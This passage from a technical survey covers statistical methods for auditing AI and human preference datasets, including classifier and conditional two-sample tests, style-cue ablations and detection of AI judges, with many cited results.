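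The 66.0% accuracy is harder to interpret because the third prompt changed several things at once, so it may not reflect only the difference in meaning that remains once style is removed. The prompt shortened the average C4 document from 425 to 371 tokens and the average FineWeb document from 621 to 489, which reduced the difference between them from 196 tokens to 118. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from length.

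Rewriting can also add features. If the same model rewrites both datasets in the same way, the total variation distance between them can't grow, but a difference can become easier to find. For instance, the rewriter might turn forum posts into lists and leave news articles as prose, and a classifier could then use the lists, which were not in the original text.

The risk is greater when each dataset passes through a different model. Mansour and Heckel generated text with three language models, one pretrained on each of RefinedWeb, DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu. A classifier separated the three generated sets with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 89.8% for the original datasets. They think this is probably because each model adds its own fingerprint. An auditor who rewrites synthetic and crowdsourced records should therefore use the same model, prompt and settings for both.

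Low accuracy can also hide a real difference. If two datasets mix the same two sources, one 60:40 and the other 40:60, even a classifier that recognizes the sources perfectly can't exceed 60% accuracy. Mansour and Heckel describe this as a fundamental limitation of the method, and it applies to preference data because developers often combine the same public collections in different proportions.

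Classifying records in bundles improves accuracy. When Mansour and Heckel joined documents from the same dataset into inputs of 2,048 tokens, accuracy on the three-way task rose to 95.2%, about ten points higher than for single documents of similar length. However, bundling leaves fewer held-out observations for the test, because each bundle counts as only one.

### A dispute over image collections

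Liu and He (2024) studied the same problem in computer vision. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, they trained a network to tell apart three large image datasets, YFCC, CC and DataComp. It reached 84.7% accuracy, while 20 people with a machine-learning background averaged 45.4%. Liu and He suspected that the network might be relying on traces of compression or colour processing, so they degraded all the images and retrained it. Accuracy was 80–81% with distorted colours, 78–81% with blur, 75–77% with added noise and 68.4% with images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. They concluded that the network used more than low-level traces.

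They also ran a control that any auditor can repeat, drawing three "datasets" at random from YFCC alone. Accuracy on held-out images stayed at about 33%, the level expected by chance. Memorization is therefore an unlikely explanation for the main result, but the control can't show whether the real differences between the collections are important or trivial.

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, trace much of the accuracy to image resolution. The collections store pictures at different sizes, and resizing them all to 224 × 224 pixels leaves traces that depend on the original size. In one experiment, three trained networks classified computer-generated textures with no content. They assigned between 746 and 831 of 1,000 textures to DataComp when the textures were 100 × 100 pixels, a common size in that collection. When the textures were 640 × 640, a common size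 in CC, the networks assigned between 493 and 571 to CC.

In a second experiment, the researchers shrank every photograph to 112 × 112 pixels and then enlarged it to 224 × 224, and accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%. In a third, they shrank and re-enlarged each image and kept only the difference between the result and the original. Networks trained on these difference images reached 88–89% accuracy, higher than networks trained on the photographs themselves.

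These experiments show that the networks can use resolution, but not that they rely on it almost entirely. The textures don't look like real photographs, so they don't show how much the networks rely on resolution when an image also has content. Shrinking a photograph to 112 × 112 removes some of its fine detail along with the traces of resizing. The difference images probably preserve the outlines of objects, because shrinking blurs edges most.

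To measure content alone, Saleknia and Sabokrou used clustering, which groups images by similarity without using their source. They converted the images to embeddings with DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, and sorted the embeddings into three clusters. The best match between clusters and collections gave 46.95% accuracy, which they call near chance, although it is almost 14 points above the 33.3% expected from guessing. A linear classifier trained on the same embeddings reached 66.9%, so the embeddings contained information about the source that clustering didn't recover.

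Some of that information may be about resolution. In another test, the researchers used an AI model to enlarge DataComp images without changing their content. The linear classifier could tell the enlarged images from the originals 76.6% of the time, while clustering stayed at 50.0%. Clustering is less sensitive to this artefact, but it can miss differences that matter because it groups records by their largest differences, which are often in subject. If two preference datasets contained the same cooking and programming questions but their judges favoured opposite kinds of answer, the clusters would probably be cooking and programming. Each would contain equal numbers from both datasets, so clustering would miss the opposite labelling rules.

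There is also direct evidence that the image collections differ in content. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, had an AI model describe each image and trained a classifier on the descriptions alone. The classifier identified the correct collection 63.8% of the time from one-sentence descriptions and 66.1% from paragraph-long ones, compared with 82.0% from the images themselves. Traces of resizing can affect a description only indirectly, through what the captioning model writes. Using only the average colour of each image gave 48.5% accuracy.

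Resolution and content can each separate the collections. Their contributions don't add up to the total accuracy, because a classifier that already recognizes an image by its content gains little from its resolution. Saleknia and Sabokrou warn that removing one trivial cue only leads a classifier to rely on the next one. Their warning is a good reason not to treat accuracy as a measure of importance, but a weaker reason to give up classifiers, since an auditor can investigate the cues one at a time.

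### Responses that reveal their author

This signal is even stronger in preference data, because language models write most of the responses and each model writes differently. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of five chatbots had written a response, and it was right 97.1% of the time, against 20% by chance. When there were only two chatbots to tell apart, accuracy was between 97.2% and 99.9%, depending on the pair.

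The researchers' ablations show that removing one kind of cue does not stop the classifier from identifying where responses came from. When they kept only the markup, such as headings, bold text and bullet points, and replaced all the words with a placeholder, accuracy was 73.1%. Markup is therefore enough to identify many responses, but accuracy was still 95.1% when they deleted the markup and punctuation, and 88.9% when they also shuffled the remaining words. Accuracy was 91.4% on paraphrases by another model and 58.1% on one-paragraph summaries. In a separate test on four smaller models, accuracy started at 96.3%. Telling the models to write at most 100 words lowered it to 93.0%, and telling them to use plain text lowered it to 91.4%.

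Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, removed cues cumulatively, which is closer to what an auditor would do. They used a simple logistic regression that combined several kinds of features to tell eight models apart, so chance accuracy was 12.5%. Accuracy fell from 81.4% to 67.0% after they cut the opening and closing words of each response and removed layout, capital letters and punctuation, and to 55.9% after they also fully paraphrased the responses. In the first step, accuracy from layout and structure features fell by about half, from 52.4% to 25.6%, while accuracy from word-based features fell only from 80.1% to 67.8%.

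Sometimes one measurement, such as length, is enough to tell most examples from two sources apart. *Style, Not Self* (2026) tests whether AI judges can identify the author of a piece of code. For solutions by Claude Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, the best judge recognized Claude's code 81.6% of the time and DeepSeek's 69.0%. Choosing the longer solution scored 89.0% on the same items. An auditor should try rules like this before training anything larger, because a rule that nearly matches the classifier offers a simple explanation of its success.

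The newest models can identify authors without training for the task. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 single texts with no list of candidates. It named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Its explanations mention habits such as spaces around dashes or a missing comma before "and", which an auditor can check for. The models are less useful for filling in missing records of authorship, because none in the study named the right developer for more than about 35% of texts from the other eight companies, and the best one identified the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

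Prompts can also reveal which dataset an example came from if people wrote the prompts in one dataset and a model generated them in the other. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) found in *Hitting a Moving Target* that a classifier can separate human from AI text almost perfectly, even from one sentence, if its training data match the test data. Differences in length did not explain the result. Their texts were mainly scientific abstracts, and chat prompts may be harder to classify, but an auditor should still expect prompts to help a classifier tell the datasets apart.

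Detectors need matching training data, which is also a reason not to reuse one from an earlier audit. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, measured the probability that a detector scores an AI text higher than a human one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On four benchmarks, detectors trained on the same benchmark scored between 0.976 and 1.000. A detector trained on peer reviews scored 0.533 on a mixed collection of other texts. A classifier two-sample test avoids this problem by training a new classifier for every comparison.

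A classifier two-sample test on whole preference records will often give an accuracy close to 100% when different models wrote the two datasets' responses, whether or not the judges agree.

### An ablation sequence for preference records

These studies suggest an order in which to remove the obvious differences. The sequence below is a proposal, not an established procedure.

| Step | How to do it | What can still separate the sources |
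|---|---|---|
| Match length | Pair each record with one from the other source whose two responses have similar lengths | Markup, wording, topic, labels |
| Strip markup | Use one fixed rule to remove headings, bullets, bold text and line breaks, and to unify quotation marks and dashes | Wording, topic, labels |
| Match generating models | Keep only records in which the same two models wrote the responses, or generate new responses with the same models | Model settings, topic, labels |
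| Match topics | Take equal numbers of records on each topic or, better, use the same prompts | Finer differences in prompts, labels |

The auditor should first split one dataset at random, keeping records with the same prompt together, and run the whole procedure on the two halves. Accuracy should be near 50%. If it isn't, the procedure has a fault, such as leakage between training and test records.

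When matching records on length, the auditor should use the lengths of the two responses without looking at which one won. In the earlier invented example, the two groups of judges had opposite tastes in length. Matching on the length of the chosen response and the length of the rejected one would make those datasets look identical, removing the difference that the audit needs to find. Similarly, if one group of judges likes bulleted lists, stripping the markup hides what they were responding to, so the auditor should keep the original text for any later comparison of labels.

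Matching the generating models will often matter most. Sun and colleagues tried to separate responses that the same model had produced with different sampling methods (ways of picking each next word). Accuracy ranged from 50.0% to 59.6%, so most of the authorship signal disappears when the model is the same. Using closely related models isn't enough, since Modarres and colleagues could still separate pairs of Llama models with 61–72% accuracy. Paraphrasing is also a poor substitute because much of the authorship signal survives it.

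At each step the auditor trains a new classifier and compares its accuracy with the previous one's. Matching discards records, which can itself lower accuracy, so part of any drop may be unrelated to the matched feature. To estimate this part, the auditor can discard the same number of records at random and see how far accuracy falls.

In an invented example, accuracy starts at 99% and falls to 97% after length matching, 94% without markup, 66% with matched models and 54% with matched topics. The large drop at the third step means that the identity of the models accounted for much of the remaining separation. The lengths may have differed substantially despite the small drop at the first step, because markup and wording may have revealed the source just as well. The auditor can check this by training a classifier on length alone. If the true final accuracy is 54%, the distance is at least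 0.08, and by the power formula the auditor needs about 960 held-out records to detect the difference four times out of five.

As with embeddings, a lower bound on the distance after stripping markup also holds for the original records. But matching drops some records, so its result applies only to those that remain. If a synthetic dataset has thousands of very long responses with no crowdsourced counterpart, the matched comparison leaves them out.

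If the classifier's accuracy falls to about 50% without the labels, the auditor can add them back. A clear gain in accuracy then suggests that the difference comes from the judges, and comparing their labels requires a separate test.

### Surface features that a reward model can learn

Formatting that explains a classifier's high accuracy can still affect models trained on the data. Mansour and Heckel trained a classifier to distinguish RefinedWeb, DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu, then applied it to text generated by models trained on each dataset. It identified the right dataset 89.2% of the time, almost as often as for the original documents. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the same model, one on responses from Llama and the other on responses from Gemma, and a classifier could tell the copies apart with 98.9% accuracy.

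Those models learned by imitating text, whereas a reward model learns from comparisons. What matters for a reward model is therefore whether a feature differs between the two responses in a pair. As a simplified case, suppose the score is r(x, y) = s(x, y) + b·f(y), where f counts the bullet points in a response, b is the weight the reward model gives them and s covers everything else. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two scores:

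$$r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)=s(x,y^+)-s(x,y^-)+b\,\big(f(y^+)-f(y^-)\big)$$

If both responses always have the same number of bullets, the last term is zero and training has no effect on b. If the chosen response usually has more bullets, a larger b reduces the loss, and the reward model learns to favour bullets, whatever the judges' reasons for their choices. An auditor can check for this by counting how often the chosen response has more of each surface feature than the rejected one.

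Real reward models are more flexible than this formula, so a feature that both responses in a pair share can still cause problems when a developer pools two datasets. In the earlier example, a stray line break ends only the synthetic responses. If the AI judge and the human annotators favour different things, a reward model could learn to apply the AI judge's preferences to text with the line break and the annotators' preferences to text without it. The preferences it applied to a new response would then depend on whether that response ended with an invisible character.

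## Telling AI judges from human judges by their labels

A classifier can easily tell who wrote a response from its text, so an auditor comparing judges needs to keep the text from identifying the source of the labels. One way is to have an AI judge and human annotators label the same pairs, with the two responses in random order. Both datasets then contain the same prompts and responses. If neither source favours the response that comes first, the labels are also half A and half B in both. Only the link between label and content can still differ, as in the earlier invented case of opposite tastes in length.

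Some tests miss a change in that link. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) compared tests on 20 data streams in which the distribution of inputs stayed the same and only the rule linking them to the outcome changed. Kernel tests and other methods that compare whole records detected the change in all five families of streams, but another type of test missed it completely in some families.

### A ten-point difference in taste

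Suppose human annotators pick the longer response 60% of the time, an AI judge picks it 70% of the time, and the two are otherwise alike. The total variation distance is then 0.10, so no classifier can be more than 55% accurate. The best classifier guesses "AI" when the longer response won and "human" when it lost, which is right for 70% of the AI judge's records and 40% of the annotators'. By the power formula, an auditor needs about 616 held-out records to detect the difference 80% of the time, plus more records to train the classifier. The rule is hard to learn because the classifier has to combine length and label.

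The difference will be smaller still if some of the "human" labels come from AI. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33–46% of crowdworkers used a language model for a summarization task. The share may be different for preference labels, since choosing between two responses takes less writing. If 40% of the annotators' labels came from the same AI judge, their rate of choosing the longer response would rise from 60% to 64%. The distance would fall to 0.06, and the auditor would need about 1,700 held-out records.

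*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check for workers who copy an AI's labels that needs no text or correct answers. It measures how closely a worker's answers track other workers' answers after accounting for an AI's labels for the same items. Honest workers should still agree in some ways that the AI's labels don't explain, whereas a worker who copies the AI adds no information beyond those labels.

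### What JD-Bench found

In *Who's Your Judge?*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a classifier can tell human from AI judgments using only the scores and the material being judged. Their benchmark, JD-Bench, adds judgments from 20 language models to four datasets with human judgments.

| Dataset | Task | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Rate one AI response | Five aspects, each from 0 to 4 |
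| HelpSteer3 | Compare two AI responses | One score from −3 to 3 |
| NeurIPS | Review a research paper | Five scores, on scales of 1–4, 1–5 or 1–10 |
| ANTIQUE | Rank three answers to a question | Relevance of each answer, from 1 to 4 |

Only HelpSteer3 consists of preference records. In the main experiments, the detector received four judgments from the same kind of judge and had to classify them as human or AI.

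Li and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models, RoBERTa and Longformer, on the scores alone and then on the scores together with the raw text. Their detector, J-Detector, replaces the raw text with a list of measurements. Some are simple properties, such as length, variety of vocabulary, readability, sentence structure and the frequency of hedging words. Others come from a language model, Qwen3-8B, which rates features such as style, wording and format and also gives its own judgment. For pairs, J-Detector includes the difference between the two responses on each simple property. A standard classifier based on decision trees then combines these measurements with the scores.

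The table below gives each detector's AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen AI-judged group higher than a randomly chosen human-judged one. As before, random guessing gives 50%.

| Detector | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer3 | NeurIPS | ANTIQUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, scores only | 99.6 | 64.5 | 99.4 | 56.8 |
| RoBERTa, scores and text | 99.6 | 63.4 | 99.3 | 56.6 |
| Longformer, scores only | 99.7 | 65.7 | 99.5 | 56.6 |
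| Longformer, scores and text | 99.7 | 64.3 | 99.4 | 48.8 |
| J-Detector, LightGBM | 100.0 | 73.3 | 99.9 | 93.3 |
| J-Detector, random forest | 100.0 | 77.0 | 99.7 | 90.6 |
| J-Detector, XGBoost | 100.0 | 73.6 | 99.8 | 92.3 |

The near-perfect results on HelpSteer2 are weak evidence that judges can be told apart by their preference labels. If one judge rated every response one point lower than another, their scores would be easy to tell apart. But both judges would rank the responses in the same order, so converting their scores to preferences would give identical labels.

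On HelpSteer3, adding the raw responses didn't help, although J-Detector's results show that the responses contain useful information. RoBERTa's 512-token limit cut off many responses, but Longformer, with a limit of 4,096, did no better. The small models probably failed to learn how the score relates to the text. J-Detector's task is easier because it receives the length difference directly and only has to combine it with the score. A larger language model might still learn the relationship from raw text, just as LLM2Vec separated chatbot answers that Mansour and Heckel's small classifier could not.

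An AUROC of *a* implies a total variation distance of at least 1 − √(2(1 − *a*)). J-Detector's best HelpSteer3 result, 77.0% for groups of four judgments, therefore implies a distance of at least about 0.32 per group. If the judgments are independent, the average distance per judgment is at least a quarter of that, or 0.08, which is close to the 0.10 in the invented example. Some of this distance may arise because Wang and colleagues, who made the dataset, kept only the three human ratings that agreed most closely.

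### Larger groups, coarser scales and mixed judges

Li and colleagues measured the effect of other conditions with F1, which combines the share of AI judgments that a detector flags with the share of its flags that are correct. On HelpSteer3, F1 rose from 63.9% for single judgments to 85.0% for groups of 16. J-Detector scores a group by adding the log-odds of its judgments, so weak evidence from each judgment accumulates.

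In the invented example, grouping 16 labels from one judge raises the best possible accuracy from 55% to about 67%. The best rule is to guess "AI" if the longer response won at least 11 times. This would help an auditor decide whether a particular annotator is using an AI. But in a comparison of two datasets, each group counts only once, as with bundled web documents. Detecting the larger margin therefore takes about 54 groups, or roughly 870 labels, instead of 616.

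The rating scale strongly affects detection. When Li and colleagues merged HelpSteer3's three strengths of preference for each response into one, F1 fell from 72.9% to 57.7%, so much of the signal came from how strongly judges expressed a preference. An auditor should keep that information if it exists. Many preference datasets record only which response won, and J-Detector would probably do worse on them than it did on HelpSteer3 with the full scale.

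Mixing judgments from several AI models lowered the detector's F1 on HelpSteer2 from 99.8% to 66.9%. If half the judgments were human, a detector that always answered "AI" would have an F1 of 66.7%. This is one reason to prefer accuracy or AUROC in an audit, and to test each AI judge separately when the records include its name.

Judgments were harder to detect when they came from larger models, reasoning models, models trained specifically as judges, or models that rank higher on LMArena. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. If the trend has continued, audits of current AI judges will need more records.

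Li and colleagues examined the 20 features with the largest coefficients to see which biases distinguished AI judges from human ones. The strongest signal was the complexity score on HelpSteer2 and the reviewer's stated confidence on the NeurIPS reviews. Measures of style and sentence structure mattered on both. Li and colleagues interpret this as evidence that AI judges favour complex responses and are overconfident. But a large coefficient on the complexity score shows only that people and AI models use that scale differently. To show that a judge favours complex responses, an auditor would have to check how often the more complex response wins.

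### Relabelling a shared set of pairs

To compare the two labelling rules directly, the auditor draws pairs from both datasets, randomizes the order of the responses, hides the existing labels, and has the AI judge and human annotators label every pair under the same instructions. The AI judge must use the same model and prompt that labelled the synthetic data. At the prices Banerjee and colleagues report, AI labels for 300 crowdsourced pairs would cost about $3, and human labels for 300 synthetic pairs about $390.

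How often AI and human judges agree is a poor measure of whether they follow the same rule. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same response in only 68% of 75 comparisons. We would expect this rate if each person had a favourite in every pair and chose it 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. An AI judge that always chose that favourite would agree with people 80% of the time, which is more often than they agree with themselves, even though it follows a different rule.

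To correct for this, the auditor needs two independent labels from each source. Suppose that, for a given pair, the first source prefers response A with probability p and the second with probability q. Two labels from the first source agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and one label from each source agrees with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Averaging the agreement within the two sources and subtracting the agreement between them leaves a simple expression:

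$$\text{agreement within}-\text{agreement between}=(p-q)^2$$

In the example of the AI judge that always picks the favourite, two human labels agree 68% of the time and two AI labels agree 100% of the time, for an average of 84%. A human label and an AI label agree 80% of the time. The gap of 4 percentage points equals (0.8 − 1)². Averaged over many pairs, the gap is zero only if the human and AI labelling rules are the same on practically all of them.

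*A Kernel-Based Conditional Two-Sample Test Using Nearest Neighbors* (Chatterjee, Niu and Bhattacharya, 2024) develops a general test of this kind that doesn't need repeated labels. Instead, it compares the labels on each item with those on the most similar items. The test assumes that both sources judged the same items and that the items are independent. For preference data, it also depends on an embedding that places pairs close together when judges would treat them alike.

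These general tests are weak at detecting small, consistent differences. If annotators pick the longer response 60% of the time and the AI judge picks it 70% of the time, the squared difference is only 0.1², or 0.01. An auditor who already suspects a preference for length should test for it directly.

McNemar's test uses only the pairs on which the sources disagree. If the sources favour length equally, the AI judge should choose the longer response in about half of those pairs. If the sources agree on 75% of all pairs, the auditor can detect the ten-point difference with about 153 pairs, or 306 labels, at the same power and false-alarm rate as before. *LLMAdBench* (2026) uses McNemar's test to compare judges of advertising in AI responses. A single judge trained on human preferences matched held-out human labels better than a majority vote of eight untrained AI judges, so pooling those judges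 didn't recover the human labelling rule.

Auditors must also compare labels of the same kind. If each annotator picks the longer response 70% of the time, the majority of three independent annotators picks it 78% of the time. A test that compares individual labels with majority votes can therefore reject the null hypothesis even if the same people produced both.

Human annotators also differ from one another. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found substantive disagreement among annotators on 39% of the pairs in one human dataset, MultiPref, and 24% in HelpSteer2. In the samples examined, verbosity played a part in 38% of these disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Two groups of annotators could therefore differ in their average taste for length because they contain different people. Before comparing people with an AI, an auditor should split the annotators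 at random into two groups and run the same test between them.

AI judges also differ from one another, and much of their disagreement seems to come from how they weigh attributes rather than how they compare responses on each attribute. *JudgeProfile* (2026) collected judgments from 21 AI models on about 50,000 response pairs. On average, two models agreed on the better response 74.0% of the time and on which response ranked higher on a given attribute 88.2% of the time. Even when they preferred opposite responses, they agreed on 83.6% of the attribute comparisons.

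In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) trained simulated bodies to stand, walk and run using either human or synthetic preferences. The results could be similar even when the two sets of labels didn't agree closely. Those tasks are much simpler than conversation, so the finding may not carry over to language models.

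### Comparing judges who saw different pairs

Relabelling isn't always possible, for example when a product's users can no longer be reached or a company has retired its AI judge. The auditor then has to compare labelling rules across datasets that contain different pairs. A conditional two-sample test is designed for this. Its null hypothesis is that, given the prompt and responses, the label has the same distribution in both datasets, even if the prompts and responses themselves are distributed differently.

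Lee, Cha and Kim (2024), in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, prove that telling two judges apart by their labels is impossible without further assumptions when the data are continuous. Any test that keeps false alarms at 5% for every possible distribution has at most a 5% chance of detecting any given real difference, because no input ever occurs twice. If people preferred A in one pair and an AI preferred B in a similar pair, they might follow different rules, or a single rule might treat the two pairs differently. Text is not continuous, but the same problem arises when no pair appears in both datasets. A workable test has to assume that similar pairs get similar labels, or something equivalent.

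One approach is to ask whether the label helps to predict the source once the pair is known. The generalized covariance measure, one of the tests that Lee and colleagues adapt, does this in four steps:

1. Train a model to predict the label from the pair, using both datasets.
2. Train another model to predict the source from the pair.
3. For each record, multiply the first model's error by the second model's error.
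4. Check whether the average product differs from zero by more than chance would explain.

Whether the test detects the difference depends on how the auditor codes the label. Suppose the label is 1 if the longer response won and 0 otherwise, and the source is 1 for AI and 0 for human. With equal numbers of records, the ten-point difference gives an average product of 0.10 × 0.25, or 0.025. If the label is instead 1 when response A won, the products average 0.025 when A is longer and −0.025 when B is longer. If the responses are in random order, these averages cancel and the test misses the difference. The auditor can avoid this by coding the label to match a suspected preference, or by using a version of the test that learns which records to weight positively and which negatively.

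The other approach adapts the classifier two-sample test. The auditor gives each record in the second dataset a weight r(x), which is how much more likely its prompt and responses x are in the first dataset than in the second. The weights make the two sets of pairs comparable, so any remaining difference lies in the labels. If h is the classifier's guess of the source, its weighted accuracy is

$$\tfrac12\,P_1(h=1)+\tfrac12\,E_2\big[r(x)\,\mathbf 1\{h=2\}\big]$$

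Here P₁ is a probability in the first dataset, E₂ is an average over the second, and the indicator is 1 when the guess is "second dataset" and 0 otherwise. With the correct weights, every classifier has an accuracy of 1/2 by this measure if the labelling rules are the same. The best possible accuracy is again 1/2 plus half a total variation distance, which now measures only the difference between the rules. *De-Biased Two-Sample U-Statistics With Application To Conditional Distribution Testing* (2024) estimates a similar average distance, with a confidence interval.

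The weak point is the weights, which exist only if both sources could have produced the same pairs. *A Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Test Using Conformal Prediction and Weighted Rank Sum* (2020) also makes this assumption. In one of Lee and colleagues' simulations, with ten variables and a sample size of 2,000, the weighted classifier test had 99% power when the weights were bounded. When they were unbounded, its power was 9%, while the covariance test reached 70%. At a sample size of only 200, the classifier test's false-alarm rate was 21.6% even with bounded weights, compared with the intended 5%. In a dataset of superconductors with 81 variables, classifier tests raised too many false alarms when a simple linear model estimated the weights, and a more flexible model reduced the problem.

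Text embeddings often have hundreds of variables, so an auditor should check the false-alarm rate before trusting either approach. One way is to draw two samples with different mixes of prompts from a single source. The labelling rule is the same in both, so the test should reject about 5% of the time. If different models wrote the responses in the two datasets, there may be almost no overlap, in which case no choice of weights will help and the auditor needs shared pairs.

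A rejection also doesn't show where the rules differ. *A Kernel Conditional Two-Sample Test* (Massiani, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that identifies the inputs for which the average outcomes differ. For preference data, this could show, for example, that an AI judge differs from people on medical questions but not on recipes.

### Who answers and how they answer

Market research faces the same problem when companies use language models to imitate consumers. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, point out that a synthetic panel can be wrong because it represents the wrong customers or because it gives the wrong answers for the right customers. They write the error in an average answer as a sum of two parts:

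$$\int [p_T(x)-p_S(x)]\,\mu_T(x)\,dx+\int p_S(x)\,[\mu_T(x)-\mu_S(x)]\,dx$$

Here x describes a customer, p is the share of such customers, and μ is their average answer. T is the target population and S is the synthetic panel. The first part is the error from who is in the panel, and the second is the error from how they answer. In preference data, x would be a prompt with its two responses, and μ would be the labelling rule.

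In an invented example, half of a shop's customers are young, and 60% of them would buy a product, compared with 20% of the older customers. The true average is therefore 40%. A synthetic panel contains 80% young customers and overstates their interest at 70%, so its average is 60%. The mix of customers accounts for 12 points of the 20-point error, and the overstated interest accounts for the other 8. Reweighting the panel to the right mix lowers its estimate to 45%, which is still 5 points too high because reweighting doesn't correct the young customers' answers.

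Tigre and Souto check the mix of customers with a classifier that sees only their characteristics, and check the answers by comparing people with AI copies that have the same characteristics. The second check resembles the shared-pairs design. In one dataset, the language model Falcon-40B answered as 2,286 respondents to a 2016 US election survey, using their demographic profiles. Because the profiles matched, differences in the answers accounted for about 97% of the error. On a scale from 0 to 100, Falcon-40B rated the Democratic Party about 19 points too low when answering as Democrats and 3 points too high when answering as Republicans. GPT-4 rated the party too high when answering as Democrats, at 84 compared with 73 for real respondents, so a finding about one AI judge may not apply to another.

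A finding about one task also may not apply to another. In the second dataset, GPT-4.1-mini imitated 2,058 people, using their answers to hundreds of earlier questions. It predicted a grocery purchase rate of 43.1%, compared with an actual rate of 44.1%, and matched 83.9% of individual decisions. To test the match within groups, Tigre and Souto calculated how much the human answers rise when the AI's answer rises by one unit. Ideally, this slope would be 1. For purchases, it was between 0.80 and 0.93 across demographic groups. For questions that test whether an irrelevant number influences people's estimates, the lowest slopes were between 0.28 and 0.37. An auditor who compares an AI judge with people only on everyday questions could likewise miss a large difference on other kinds of prompts.

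## Seven feedback datasets described feature by feature

A two-sample test can show that two groups of judges follow different labelling rules, but not what either group favours. Movva and colleagues developed a method called WIMHF, after the title of their paper, that describes judges' preferences in short phrases, such as "refuses user's request", and estimates how much each one changes a response's chance of winning. They applied it to seven datasets: LMArena; HH-RLHF; PRISM and Community Alignment, in which annotators started conversations about values with chatbots; a Reddit dataset, in which upvotes determine which of two comments is preferred; PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset; and the preference mixture for the open model Tulu 3. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because text embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer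 is right.

### From two embeddings to 32 features

WIMHF first converts each response to an embedding of 1,536 numbers and subtracts one embedding from the other. Anything the two responses share largely cancels out, including much of their topic and any formatting quirk that appears in both. A sparse autoencoder then summarizes what is left. This is a small neural network with an encoder, which turns the 1,536 numbers into 32 features, and a decoder, which rebuilds the original numbers from those features as well as it can:

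$$e_\Delta=e_A-e_B,\qquad z=\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,e_\Delta+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat e_\Delta=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimizes the gap between the reconstructed difference and the real one. The TopK step keeps the largest values and sets the rest to zero, which leaves about four active features per pair. With so few active, the reconstruction is best when each feature represents a difference that recurs across many pairs. A feature's value is positive when response A has more of it and negative when response B does.

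At this point the features have no names. To name one, Movva and colleagues gave a language model five pairs with unusually large values of that feature and asked what distinguished the responses. They did this five times with different pairs and kept the best description. To check a description, they had a second model mark whether it fitted response A, response B or neither in each of 300 other pairs. The description's fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the feature's values.

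On average, 19.6 of a dataset's 32 features had a description with statistically significant fidelity, and the researchers dropped the rest. Only 4.9 passed when they replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, a standard method that summarizes data by its directions of greatest variation. However, with 300 pairs and a correction for 32 tests, a correlation of only about 0.18 is enough to pass, and the average fidelity was 0.33. A description therefore gives a general idea of a feature, not a definition, and Movva and colleagues advise reading pairs with a range of values before relying on it.

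The last step is a logistic regression that predicts the label from one feature at a time:

$$P(\text{A wins})=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\,\ell)$$

Here zⱼ is the value of feature j, βⱼ is its effect and ℓ is the difference in word count. Including ℓ separates a feature's effect from that of length, since some features tend to appear in longer answers. The researchers then convert the effect to a change in win rate, which is the predicted chance that a response wins when it has more of the feature than its rival, minus the chance when it has less, with the difference in length held fixed. A change of −31 points means that the response with more of the feature wins about 34.5% of the time against a rival of equal length.

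### What a dataset can measure

Movva and colleagues distinguish measurable preferences from expressed preferences. Measurable preferences are the ways the two responses in a pair differ, and they describe the response factor of the data. Expressed preferences are the features that predict the label, and they describe the labelling rule. If both responses in every pair are polite, politeness is not a measurable preference, and no one can tell from the labels whether the judges value it.

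PRISM and Community Alignment both asked annotators to start conversations guided by their values, but their responses vary in different ways because of how they were generated. PRISM sampled its responses from 21 language models, using a setting that makes their output more varied. These responses differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages at all with a question about, for example, abortion. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four responses when explicitly asked for diverse values. Those responses are similar in style but differ in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options.

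A team can find out which preferences a dataset can measure without any labels, so it can check this before paying annotators. Comparing the measurable preferences across datasets is also a good first step in an audit. For example, if refusals occur in 16% of the pairs from a live product but in almost none of the synthetic pairs, a regression on the synthetic data would find no preference about refusals, even if the AI judge has a strong one.

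### Opposite verdicts on refusals

The table gives one or two features from each dataset. "Share of pairs" is how often the responses differ in the feature.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
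| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 | 27% |
| PRISM | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |
| Tulu 3 | Uses coherent, fluent language | +43 | 10% |

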